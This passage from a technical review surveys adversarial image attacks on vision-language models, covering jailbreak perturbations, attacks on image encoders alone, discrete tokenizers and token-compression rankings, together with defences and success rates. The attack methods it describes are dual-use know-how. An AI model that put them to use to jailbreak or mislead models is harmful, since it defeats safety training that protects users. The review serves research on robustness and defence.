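It is less clear that the match is close enough for the change to be invisible. Salvatore and colleagues calculated distances for an idealised set, an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 pixel values. As the ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to full, the expected squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a typical change of about 33/255 per value, well above the limits set in most attacks. The geometry makes it plausible that small perturbations exist, but the direct evidence comes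 from attacks that find them.

### What the attacker searches for

A language model has no single "cat" score to push up. An attacker who wants a particular text has to make each of its tokens likely in turn. The quantity to change is the *loss*, which is small when the model finds a text likely:

$$L(x,q,y)=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *y* is a text made of tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms of attack. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants a specific output and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises its loss. In an *untargeted* attack, any wrong output will do, and the attacker maximises the loss of the correct one:

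$$\min_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta,q,y^{\text{target}})\quad\text{or}\quad\max_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta,q,y^{\text{true}}),\qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A jailbreak is usually a targeted attack that aims for some form of compliance with a forbidden request. The model turns pixels into probabilities through a chain of smooth or nearly smooth operations, so a white-box attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to all 150,528 pixel values in one backward pass. The attacker uses the slope to decide which way to move each value, as with the weights in the toy model. Because the network isn't linear, the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the slope each time.

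Image jailbreaks of this kind date from 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that a single optimised image could make a safety-trained model comply with many different requests, as Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) recount in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*.

Later attacks gave much finer control. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL) write exact sentences of the attacker's choice. Across combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts, they succeeded in about 90% of cases on average. Their jailbreak tests used the same method to control how the model's answer began. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, perturbations of 4/255 raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 99.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 0.6% to 88.1%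 for DeepSeek-VL. LLaVA's rise to 97.1% is less informative because its rate was already 42.8% with unaltered images.

Long targets are harder to force than short ones. If each of twelve tokens has a 90% chance of coming out as intended, the whole sentence appears only 28% of the time. The loss can also be low even when the attack fails, because during the search the model receives the correct earlier words of the target before predicting each new one, but in use it has to write those words itself. If the first word comes out wrong, the rest of the target may never appear, even if it was very likely to follow the correct word. Wang and colleagues found that the standard method for attacking image classifiers failed to produce exact sentences from LLaVA, and got their results with a different optimisation method.

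### Why text is harder to search

An attacker who changes text can't follow the slope in small steps, because tokens come from a fixed list and can't be changed by 1%. The attacker can compute which way to move a token's vector to lower the loss, but most vectors in that direction don't correspond to any token. Switching to the nearest token is a large jump, and the slope is a poor predictor of the loss after it.

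Image files are also discrete, since each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. But rounding a pixel value changes it by at most 0.5, so a perturbation computed on a continuous scale usually still works after rounding.

An attacker who changes the image has a better way of searching than one who changes the text, and also has far more candidates to choose from. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10<sup>94</sup> combinations. At a budget of 4/255, each of the image's 150,528 pixel values has up to nine options, which gives up to about 10<sup>143,640</sup> images.

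Wang and colleagues compared a model's sensitivity to image and text changes by adding random noise to the image and, separately, replacing words in the prompt with synonyms. The noise changed the model's output probabilities more. This is weak evidence that the model is more sensitive to images, because a synonym preserves most of a word's meaning and nobody has defined an equivalent amount of noise. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the model tolerates smaller perturbations of images than of text. But the proof compares distances between images with distances between word substitutions, which have no common unit.

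Text attacks can still work. Zini and colleagues cite research by Zou and colleagues, who used gradients to search for text suffixes that jailbreak language models and found that some also worked on closed models.

### How much text one vector can control

Stanislav Fort, an independent researcher, took the comparison further by measuring how much output an attacker gets for each input vector. He first published the result in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). The later conference version, Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, describes the laws as upper bounds on susceptibility. In these experiments the attacker skips the image altogether and writes directly into the vectors that enter a text-only language model. Two formulas summarise the theory:

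$$t_{\max}=\frac{\kappa f a}{n},\qquad \kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}$$

- $t_{\max}$ is the longest output, in tokens, that the attacker can dictate.
- *a* is the number of input vectors the attacker controls, and *f* is the fraction of the entries in each vector that the attacker can change.
- *n* is the number of different prompts that one perturbation must work on at the same time, each with its own target text.
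- κ, the *attack multiplier*, is the number of output tokens the attacker controls per fully controlled input vector.
- *d* is the number of entries in a vector, and *p* is the number of bits that store each entry.
- *V* is the size of the vocabulary.
- χ, the *attack resistance*, is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each bit of output.

The formula for κ comes from counting bits. A vector gives the attacker *dp* bits to work with. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of *V* takes $\log_2 V$ bits, and each of these costs χ bits of input. For a small model with *d* = 512, *p* = 16 and *V* = 50,000, and with χ = 20,

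$$\kappa=\frac{512\times16}{20\times15.6}\approx 26$$

One controlled vector would therefore dictate about 26 output tokens. Fort measured 24.2 for Pythia-70M, an open model with vectors of this size.

The formula can't predict κ on its own, because Fort calculates χ from the measured κ. The theory's testable claims are that $t_{\max}$ grows in proportion to *a*/*n*, and that χ is similar across models. The first holds up well in Pythia-1.4B, where a straight-line fit gives κ = 119:

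| Vectors controlled (*a*) | Prompts at once (*n*) | Measured $t_{\max}$ | Predicted with κ = 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 910 | 952 |
| 4 | 1 | 511 | 476 |
| 2 | 1 | 262 | 238 |
| 1 | 1 | 124 | 119 |
| 1 | 2 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 4 | 34 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 15 |

The evidence for a constant χ is more mixed. χ ranges from 15 to 25 in the five Pythia models but is 49 in Phi-1, a Microsoft model. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, yet an attacker who controls one vector can dictate about three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B. Something besides vector size must affect how easily an attacker can steer a model, and Fort suggests that adversarial training would probably change χ too.

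"Dictate" also overstates what Fort measured. Fort used random tokens as targets and defined success as the share that the model predicted correctly. $t_{\max}$ is the length at which this share falls to 50% on a fitted curve, so at that length the attacker gets only about half the tokens right.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter standard in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* and still found similar or greater control. They were studying how much text a single vector can store, not attacks, so they trained one vector per text and placed it at the start of the model's input. They required the model to predict at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens at each step. For sequences of random words, Pythia-1.4B reproduced 139 tokens, close to Fort's figure for the same model.

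Newer models did better. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 316 tokens of random words from one vector. Its vectors could in theory hold 1,931 tokens, which implies an attack resistance of about 6. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 792 tokens of random words and 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose. Prose is easier because the model can predict much of it unaided, and an attacker is more likely to want prose than random words. Newer models may therefore be easier to steer through their input vectors than Fort's results suggest, possibly because better training for ordinary use makes them respond so precisely.

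Fort also tested an attacker who could only swap tokens in the prompt. In Pythia-70M, this attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, which made controlling a vector about 200 times as effective as controlling a token. Vectors are more effective because each has 8,192 bits, while a token has only about 16. But token swaps needed fewer bits of input for each bit of output, about 8 compared with 22 for vectors. Fort's search was greedy, choosing one token at a time, so a better search might need fewer than eight tokens.

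### From vectors back to pixels

Fort cites multimodal models as a practical reason to worry about these results, because images enter the language model as vectors. He uses Flamingo as his example, but the threat applies better to LLaVA and PaliGemma, since they put image vectors directly into the input sequence.

Even there, the law can only give an upper bound. Someone who writes the vectors directly can use any set that an image can produce, as well as sets that no image can. Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation, while an image attacker must stay within ε at every pixel. The encoder also restricts what can reach the language model. PaliGemma's linear projector expands vectors of 1,152 entries to 2,048, so the results can vary in at most 1,152 independent directions. This acts like setting *f* to 0.56. The encoder's own layers may also discard much of what the attacker changes.

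A budget of 4/255 gives an attacker nine options for each pixel value, or about 3.2 bits, which adds up to about 477,000 bits in a 224×224 image. PaliGemma turns an image of this size into 256 vectors of 2,048 entries, which hold 8.4 million bits at 16 bits per entry. If controlling one bit of output takes 20 bits of input (χ = 20) and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an attacker who controlled all the vectors could dictate about 27,000 tokens, while one limited to the pixel budget could dictate about 1,500. This is only a rough illustration, because pixels pass through the encoder first, and controlling each bit of output might then take many more bits of input.

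No one appears to have published a measurement of κ for a current multimodal model. Fort tested text-only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Kuratov and colleagues tested ones with up to 8 billion. Wang and colleagues came closest, by changing only pixels to make models write whole sentences. They report that longer targets are harder, but measuring κ would require increasing the target length at a fixed ε until the success rate fell to 50%, then repeating this for images of different sizes.

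The upper limit may not matter much for many attacks, because they need to control only a little text. A jailbreak can succeed by controlling just the opening of an answer, since the model tends to continue as it started. A misleading caption is at most a sentence long. Wang and colleagues' results show that several open models are clearly vulnerable to attacks of that length.

### Attacks on the encoder alone

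The attacks above compute slopes through the whole model, so we can't tell from them which part of it fails. In August 2026, Zini and colleagues attacked the encoder alone. Their attacker has the encoder's weights but doesn't use the language model. For a targeted attack, they altered an image until the encoder's output for it resembled the output for a second image they had chosen. For an untargeted attack, they altered the image to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value.

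The experiment paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a random target image. A typical task might be to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The whole model then described the altered image in one sentence. A small language model judged whether that description matched the target (in targeted attacks) or differed from the original description (in untargeted attacks).

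| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9% | 25% | 94% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41% | 46% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26% | 30% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2% | 2% | 93% |

The untargeted attack almost always worked, so an attacker who only wants to spoil a model's description needs only the encoder. But these budgets are much larger than 4/255, since an ε of 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255, a fifth of the full range. Zini and colleagues also don't report a control with random noise of the same size, or how often the judge calls two descriptions of the same image different. The untargeted scores therefore include an unknown number of cases that random noise or a strict judge would have produced anyway.

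Noise wouldn't make a model describe one particular unrelated image, so it is a poor explanation for the targeted results. Granite-Vision's 41% is good evidence that an attacker can choose what the model reports seeing by attacking the encoder alone. Quadrupling the allowed size of the changes raised this only to 46%, so something else must be limiting the attack. The search may have stopped too early, or the encoder's output may be numerically close to the target's but still lack features that the language model relies on.

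Phi-3.5-Vision looks robust to Zini and colleagues' targeted attack, but the result may be specific to their method, which attacks only the image encoder. Wang and colleagues attacked the whole of a related model, Phi-3, and made it write chosen sentences in about 90% of cases. Their attack could use any image that produced the right words, whereas Zini and colleagues needed an image whose encoding imitated that of one specific image. Attacking only the encoder also limits the attacker to outputs that some other picture would produce.

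The encoder attack takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-VL it took about 100 seconds per image, while Zini and colleagues' search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The saving would be greater for larger models. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter version uses the same encoder as the 3-billion version, and that encoder makes up only 0.9% of the larger model's parameters. An image computed on the small model's encoder should distort the large model's encoding in the same way, but Zini and colleagues didn't test whether the large model would then write the wrong description.

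An earlier paper, *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), directly attacked the image tokens the encoder outputs. It gives examples of LLaVA failing on prompts unrelated to the picture, so a corrupted encoding can apparently disrupt more than the description of the image.

### What later layers do with a corrupted image

In *Corrupted but Correct* (October 2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues report that a model often answers correctly even when an image's encoding is corrupted, so the encoder's output alone doesn't determine the answer. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, aiming to make it caption 200 ordinary photographs as "A coconut." They first optimised each perturbation against the encoder alone, then refined it through the whole model, with a budget of 16/255. In some cases the loss for the target caption fell almost to zero, yet the model still described the photograph correctly when it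 wrote freely.

To see where the target disappeared, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. This ranks the vocabulary as if the model had to answer at that point. They compared the rank of "coconut" in attacked and unaltered versions of each image, first at the projector's output and then through the language model's 28 layers. In the table below, a negative number means the attack moved "coconut" closer to the top.

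| Group | Images | Change in rank at the projector | Change in rank at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Encoder stage succeeded, but no "coconut" in the output | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant | 50, sampled from 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

In the resistant group, the attack made "coconut" more likely at the projector but less likely by the final layer, compared with the unaltered image. The reversal came around layers 15–18. This suggests that the language model sometimes suppresses a corrupted visual signal. Arokiaraj and colleagues propose that those layers store knowledge about what usually appears together, and that this knowledge corrects the image. They couldn't run activation patching to test the cause, so the evidence is correlational, and it comes from one model and one target phrase.

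They also say that the language model amplifies the corruption in susceptible images, but in their measurements the shift towards "coconut" shrinks from 5,724 places to 3,754. The corruption weakens in both groups of images, though enough of it survives in the susceptible ones to control what the model writes.

Their broader conclusion, that the language model rather than the encoder determines whether an attack succeeds, is harder to accept. They classed an image as resistant when the first stage of the attack, which targets only the encoder, failed to bring its loss below a threshold, so the two groups differed at the encoder by definition. The rank at the projector also changed about 58% more in the susceptible group than in the resistant one, which doesn't fit their description of the corruption as uniform.

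Another of their central findings may be a measurement error. They report that once the model has written "A", the word "coconut" ranks 3,488th in the vocabulary for all 200 images, with or without an attack. They interpret this as a property of the model that the attack cannot change. But photographs of a truck and of a bird should produce at least slightly different rankings, so the images may never have reached the model in this measurement.

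Simple image statistics barely predicted which photographs were vulnerable. A measure of texture that predicts vulnerability in older image classifiers had a correlation of −0.05 with the attack's loss. Susceptibility varied more with the subject of the photograph. Between half and two-thirds of the images of trucks and trains were susceptible, but none of the images of birds and beds were. A defender would therefore struggle to identify risky images by texture alone.

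The suppression might also disappear under a better attack. Only 38 of the 200 images (19%) produced the target word, whereas Wang and colleagues forced exact sentences from Qwen2-VL, the previous model in the series, about 90% of the time. Arokiaraj and colleagues used a variant of the standard method that Wang and colleagues had found inadequate on LLaVA. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different models and targets. Still, a search that directly rewards the right words may well find perturbations that the later layers don't correct. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurements on images from the more successful attack would show whether the language model still suppresses their effect.

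## Does a narrower channel make a model safer?

A narrower channel should limit what an attacker can do. Two common designs can be used to test this, although engineers adopted them for other reasons. One is the discrete tokenizer, as in Chameleon, and the other is token compression, which drops or merges most of the image tokens to save computing time.

### Rounding to the nearest code

For each vector $h_i$ that its encoder computes, a discrete tokenizer keeps only the number of the closest entry $e_k$ in its codebook:

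$$q_i=\arg\min_k\lVert h_i-e_k\rVert$$

This step is *quantisation*. The language model receives the code $q_i$ and never the vector itself.

In a codebook with two entries, at 0 and 1 on a line, a perturbation that moves a vector from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect because both values round to 0, but one that moves a vector from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the code from 0 to 1. Quantisation therefore erases some small changes and magnifies others, depending on how close the vector is to a boundary between codes.

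Rounding vectors to codes also interferes with attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. Moving a vector within the region that rounds to the same code doesn't change the loss, so the gradient there is zero. At the region's boundary, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined. Computing the exact gradient through the lookup therefore gives the attacker no direction to follow.

The attacker can get around this by computing the slope through a smooth approximation of the lookup. The approximation can be rough, as long as the slope usually points towards codes that lower the loss. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that rough approximations were good enough to attack image classifiers that quantise their input.

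### Chameleon with and without its quantiser

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to Chameleon. They trained a small network to imitate the lookup, then used it to search for images that would make the 7-billion-parameter model begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. The attacker had access to the model's weights and could change the image without limit.

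They made one image for each of 80 requests and got harmful answers to 71.3% of them, compared with 63.8% for GCG, Zou and colleagues' search for text suffixes, and 2.5% without an attack. They estimated that a successful image took a little over a third as much computation as a successful suffix, even though the image attack could change 1,024 tokens and the text attack only 20.

But the 71.3% comes from runs that used the imitation, which produced a weighted mixture of codes, instead of the real quantiser. When Rando and colleagues put the quantiser back, success fell to 47.5%. Another version of the imitation skipped the codes and sent vectors straight to the language model. Attacks using that version had a success rate of 70.0% with the imitation in place and 0% with the real quantiser. The text attack therefore did better than either image attack on the model as Meta released it.

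An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave the quantiser out, but also has better options. Rando and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from the model's activations and got harmful answers to up to 81.3% of the requests. The lower figures are more relevant to an attacker who sends an image to someone else's service. The images didn't transfer to other models, and Circuit Breakers, a defence trained only on text attacks, cut their success rate to below 4% even with the imitation in place.

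Quantisation gave Chameleon some protection, but 47.5% probably understates what a better attack could achieve. Rando and colleagues optimised their images using an approximation of the lookup and only afterwards tested them on the real codes. An attacker can instead compute the model's output with the real lookup and use the approximation only for the gradient, so that the search improves the output the released model would produce.

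Chameleon's low capacity doesn't rule out such an attack. Its codes carry at most 13,312 bits per image, and choosing one token from its vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits. If controlling each bit of output takes 20 bits of input, roughly what Fort measured in the Pythia models, an attacker could control about 42 tokens with one image. This estimate is very rough, but 42 tokens would cover the opening of an answer, which may be all an attacker needs to control for a jailbreak. A channel narrow enough to prevent this would probably also be too narrow for ordinary pictures.

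### A tokenizer that fails at 2/255

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, used the stronger kind of search with a small perturbation budget. They tested UniTok, a tokenizer trained both to reconstruct images and to match them to text, as an image classifier on three datasets. Its accuracy averaged 84.1% on unaltered images and fell to 0% on all three datasets at ε = 2/255.

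They also attacked the tokenizer alone, without using its codebook or the correct labels, much as Zini and colleagues attacked ordinary encoders. This often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole classifier, though it was weaker when only the smallest changes to the image were allowed. They could make a language model write a caption that suited a different image by altering the input image so that its encoding resembled that of the other.

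Chameleon may have partly resisted attack while UniTok collapsed because a jailbreak requires more precise control than making a classifier fail. A classifier fails if enough codes change to almost anything else, whereas a jailbreak needs codes that push the model towards a particular kind of answer. Sudden jumps between codes make that control harder, but they don't help much against an attacker who only wants to corrupt the image.

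The lookup can also help a defender. A tokenizer doesn't need to produce exactly the same vector for an attacked image, only one that rounds to the same code. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned UniTok's encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs, training it to produce vectors close to those the original encoder gave for the clean versions. This took one pass through the photographs and no labels, and it left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. They repeated the training with four perturbation budgets:

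| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original UniTok) | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Training at 8/255 brings accuracy under the smaller attack back to 65.1%, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.3 points. Larger training budgets lower clean accuracy further, with almost no benefit. The pattern was similar for TiTok, another tokenizer, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested inside a model for classifying and retrieving images. Its average score under a 2/255 attack rose from 4.0% to 55.2%, while its clean score fell from 77.3% to 72.2%.

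The original UniTok had the same codebook and no resistance, so quantisation alone can't explain the improvement. Quantisation may have made the training more effective by rounding away the remaining changes, but measuring that would require the same training on an otherwise identical encoder without a codebook lookup.

### Dropping tokens to save time

The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, and image tokens often make up most of the input. Token compression reduces this cost by keeping only the tokens that seem most useful. One widely used method, FastV, lets the language model process all the image tokens for a few layers, then ranks them by how much attention they receive from the text:

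$$s_j=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}a_{ij}$$

Here $s_j$ is the importance of image token *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from text token *i* to image token *j*, and *R* is a chosen set of text tokens (in FastV, just the last one). The method keeps the highest-scoring image tokens, up to a fixed share of the total, and deletes the rest. Other methods rank tokens inside the encoder before the language model receives them, or merge similar ones.

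Dropping tokens narrows the channel much less than quantisation does. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 produces vectors of 1,024 entries, so at 16 bits per entry a single vector can hold up to 16,384 bits, more than all of Chameleon's codes for an image combined. But dropping tokens also means ranking them, and the ranking determines which parts of the picture reach later layers. Those layers can't recover what was discarded.

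Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) showed in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* that the choice of which tokens to drop is fragile even without an attacker. They added random noise of up to 16/255 or 32/255 per pixel value to images from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present. The noise lowered the accuracy of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL more when the models dropped tokens than when they kept them all, and the loss grew as they dropped more.

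Noise could cause this loss by damaging the content of the tokens that remain, or by changing which tokens remain. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the model a noisy picture but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean one. Performance recovered almost to its level on clean pictures. The noisy tokens therefore still contained enough information to answer the questions, and the model made errors mainly because it had kept the wrong ones.

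### An attack on the ranking

Zhang and colleagues then designed a white-box attack on the ranking. It alters only the parts of the picture that matter least, so that they rise in the ranking and displace the parts that matter most. Compression discards these displaced parts, which a model that keeps all its tokens can still use to answer.

To measure this difference they defined a *compression sensitivity gap*, the share of clean accuracy that survives the attack without compression minus the share that survives with it:

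$$\text{gap}=\frac{M_{\text{attacked, full}}}{M_{\text{clean, full}}}-\frac{M_{\text{attacked, compressed}}}{M_{\text{clean, compressed}}}$$

The attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 97.8% to 92.0% when the model used all its tokens, and from 88.4% to 36.3% when it used only 20% of them. LLaVA therefore kept about 94% of its accuracy in the first case and 41% in the second, a gap of 53 points. The average gap over all the models, datasets and compression methods was 47.61%.

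Zhang and colleagues compare this with 2.36% for baseline attacks in their introduction, but in their detailed results that figure belongs to random noise. Earlier optimised attacks, computed on the uncompressed model, gave unstable and often negative gaps. On TextVQA, one such attack left LLaVA with 13.1% accuracy when it kept all its tokens and 19.6% when it kept a fifth of them, because compression had removed some of the attack along with most of the image. A small gap therefore does not show that a model is safe. If an attack already ruins the model's answers when it keeps all its tokens, compression cannot make them much worse.

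The budget of 32/255 is also large, although the changes avoid the important parts of the picture. A transfer version needs no access to the target model or its compression settings, and its average gap was still 29.97%. But this version adds a border covering about 30% of the image patches and doesn't limit the changes there. Zhang and colleagues argue that the border could pass for a natural margin, but a careful viewer might well notice it.

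In the same month, a separate group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), made a related criticism of earlier robustness tests in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*. They pointed out that existing attacks optimise an image for the full set of tokens, while a compressed model uses only some of them, so these attacks can miss weaknesses in compressed models.

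### Smaller changes and less access

The attacks in two studies from September 2026 needed much smaller perturbations and access only to the encoder. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted a compression failure only if the model answered correctly before the attack, both with and without compression, and after the attack answered correctly with all 576 tokens but wrongly with the compressed set.

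The attack caused such failures in 20.35% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks, four compression methods and four levels of compression, but caused errors with the full set of tokens in only 6.92%. Failures became more common as compression increased, from 12.04% with 192 tokens left to 28.78% with 32. On one compression method, removing the part of the attack that targets the ranking reduced the failure rate from 18.22% to 3.68%, which is good evidence that the ranking is the weak point.

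Li and colleagues also tried to reverse compression failures from an older encoder attack by swapping 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Choosing the swaps with knowledge of the correct answer reversed 42.0% of the failures. Random swaps of the same size reversed 17.4%, so some of these failures were marginal. This is expected, because the researchers had stopped the older attack as soon as it caused a failure.

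Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar effect at 2/255. LLaVA kept 96.3% of its accuracy on the attacked images when it used all its tokens. Among the questions it could still answer correctly from both the full attacked image and the compressed clean one, it got 22.1% wrong when the attacked image was compressed. The attack lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with all 576 tokens, 9.3 with 64 and 15.6 with 16.

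Li and colleagues measured a failure rate of 3.24% for the January attack, while Yan and colleagues measured 15.7%. The two studies defined the rate slightly differently and used different questions and levels of compression, so it is too early to say how much the newer attacks improve on the January one. Five researchers worked on both studies, which makes an independent replication more valuable. Still, both studies found errors that a test with all the tokens would miss. A developer could easily overlook these errors by testing the full model and then releasing a compressed one, or by running a system that drops more tokens when its servers are busy.

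Defenders can try to make the ranking more stable. Li and colleagues ranked the tokens in four copies of the image, shifted by up to seven pixels, and combined the rankings. This lowered the failure rate on one compression method from 18.22% to 3.39%. When an adaptive attacker optimised the image for all four copies, the failure rate was 12.70%, compared with 17.04% for the same attack without the defence. The defence therefore prevented about four-fifths of the failures when the attacker didn't know about it, and about a quarter when the attacker adapted to it.

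### Does dropping tokens make jailbreaks easier?

The compression attacks above cause wrong answers. The evidence is mixed on whether compression also weakens a model's refusals.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on three collections of ready-made jailbreaks:

| Compression | Tokens removed | Attack success rate |
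|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% |
| Random tokens dropped | 75% | 52.7% |
| Six importance rankings | 75% | 59.8–63.2% |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8% |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0% |

Dropping three-quarters of the tokens at random made almost no difference, so the number of tokens can't explain the higher success rates. Wang, Lyu and colleagues argue that importance rankings keep the objects or words in the foreground, which carry the harmful meaning in a jailbreak image, and discard the harmless background. Attention weights must add up to a fixed total, so the foreground then receives more of it. They express this as the harmful share of the attention to the image:

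$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

where *S* is the weight of the harmful tokens and *N* that of the background. Suppose 20 of 100 equally weighted tokens are harmful, so that ρ is 20%. Dropping 75 tokens at random leaves about 5 harmful ones out of 25, which is still 20%. Dropping 75 background tokens leaves 20 harmful ones out of 25, or 80%.

In one experiment, spreading a compressed model's attention more evenly over the image tokens lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 58%. This supports the paper's explanation, but the effect is modest.

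LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini use learned queries to combine information from the whole image into a few vectors, so they don't have to choose which patches to keep. Wang, Lyu and colleagues credit this for the lower success rates of attacks on these models. But the models were trained separately, so differences in training might also explain the lower rates.

One proposed defence puts some background tokens back and moves the model's attention towards them. For one token-ranking method, it lowered the attack success rate from 62.3% to 50.2%, slightly below the rate for the uncompressed model. Moving the attention accounted for most of the reduction. On one benchmark, restoring the tokens alone lowered the success rate only from 65.9% to 63.9%, while moving the attention alone lowered it to 53.6%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence.

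### When pruning improves refusals

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a method that looks similar. They drop the image tokens that receive the least attention from the second half of the text, on the theory that tokens poorly aligned with language disturb the model's safety training. Across three jailbreak benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 20.4% to 33.7% and its share of harmless answers from 40.0% to 50.1%. Ordinary compression methods either barely changed the share of harmless answers or lowered it.

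The layer at which the model drops image tokens may explain much of the disagreement. FastV drops them after an early layer, and in Gu and colleagues' tests it left the share of harmless answers at 39.8%. Their own method worked best on one benchmark at layers 13–17 of 28. By then, the text tokens may have collected much of what they need from the image, as Salazar and colleagues found for some tasks, so dropping image tokens would have a different effect than at the start. The studies also used different models, so a fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and jailbreaks.

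Qwen2.5-VL may also have followed fewer harmful instructions because it could read fewer of them. SafeBench, one of Gu and colleagues' benchmarks, puts the instructions in the image as written words, and their method lowered the model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 861 to 753. Poorer reading can't be the full explanation, though, because FastV also lowered the OCRBench score, to 799, while refusals on SafeBench fell from 19% to zero.

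Some of the improvement depends on choosing the best layer for each benchmark. With one fixed layer, refusals on SafeBench still rose from 19.0% to 30.5%, but on MM-SafetyBench they rose only from 33.7% to 35.6%, compared with 39.5% at the best layer. AdaShield, a prompt-based defence, reached a refusal rate of 72.0% on SafeBench, and combining it with pruning gave 93.8%. Pruning may therefore be more useful alongside other defences than in place of them.

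Gu and colleagues also tested images with adversarial perturbations. At 16/255, pruning raised the refusal rate from 92.3% to 97.1%. But this is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker, because the images had been optimised for an older model, Qwen2-VL, and the newer model already refused most of the requests without pruning. An adaptive attacker would compute the perturbation on the newer model with pruning switched on.

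Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, prune tokens purely as a defence, not to save time. Their method compares the activations of image and text tokens with those of an instruction to answer safely, removes the tokens that differ most in two fairly early layers, and restores harmless information afterwards. In experiments on three models, removing harmful input from two to four consecutive layers lowered the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%. They trace the harm to roughly 1% of the tokens, but the drop to 4.2% is weaker evidence for removing so few than it may seem, because that experiment appears to have removed the whole image or the whole text from the affected layers. The finished defence removes 10% of the tokens.

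### Which kinds of narrowing help

A smaller channel helps if it discards something the attack needs and the user can do without. An application that never has to read small print could accept the loss of reading ability that Gu and colleagues report, but a document assistant could not. Quantisation can also help if training keeps attacks from pushing vectors into the wrong code, as in the fine-tuned UniTok. Without that training, an attacker can also target the boundaries between codes.

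Compression creates a new target when the image itself determines what the model keeps, because whoever supplies the image can influence the selection. The attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 show that a small change can be enough. A fixed rule, such as averaging neighbouring patches, has no ranking to manipulate, but it doesn't reliably stop jailbreaks. Gu and colleagues also tested averaging, which raised the share of harmless answers from 26.1% to 31.9% in LLaVA-OneVision but left it almost unchanged in Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker can still optimise an image for the averaged tokens.

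## Do the attacks work on models whose weights are secret?

Almost every attack described so far requires the weights of the target model, or at least of its encoder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an attacker who wants to reach one of those models through an image has two options. One is to compute an image on an open model and hope that it transfers to the secret one. The other is to skip the computation and put the attack in the picture's visible content, such as a written instruction, which the model processes as its designers intended.

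### Images that work only where they were made

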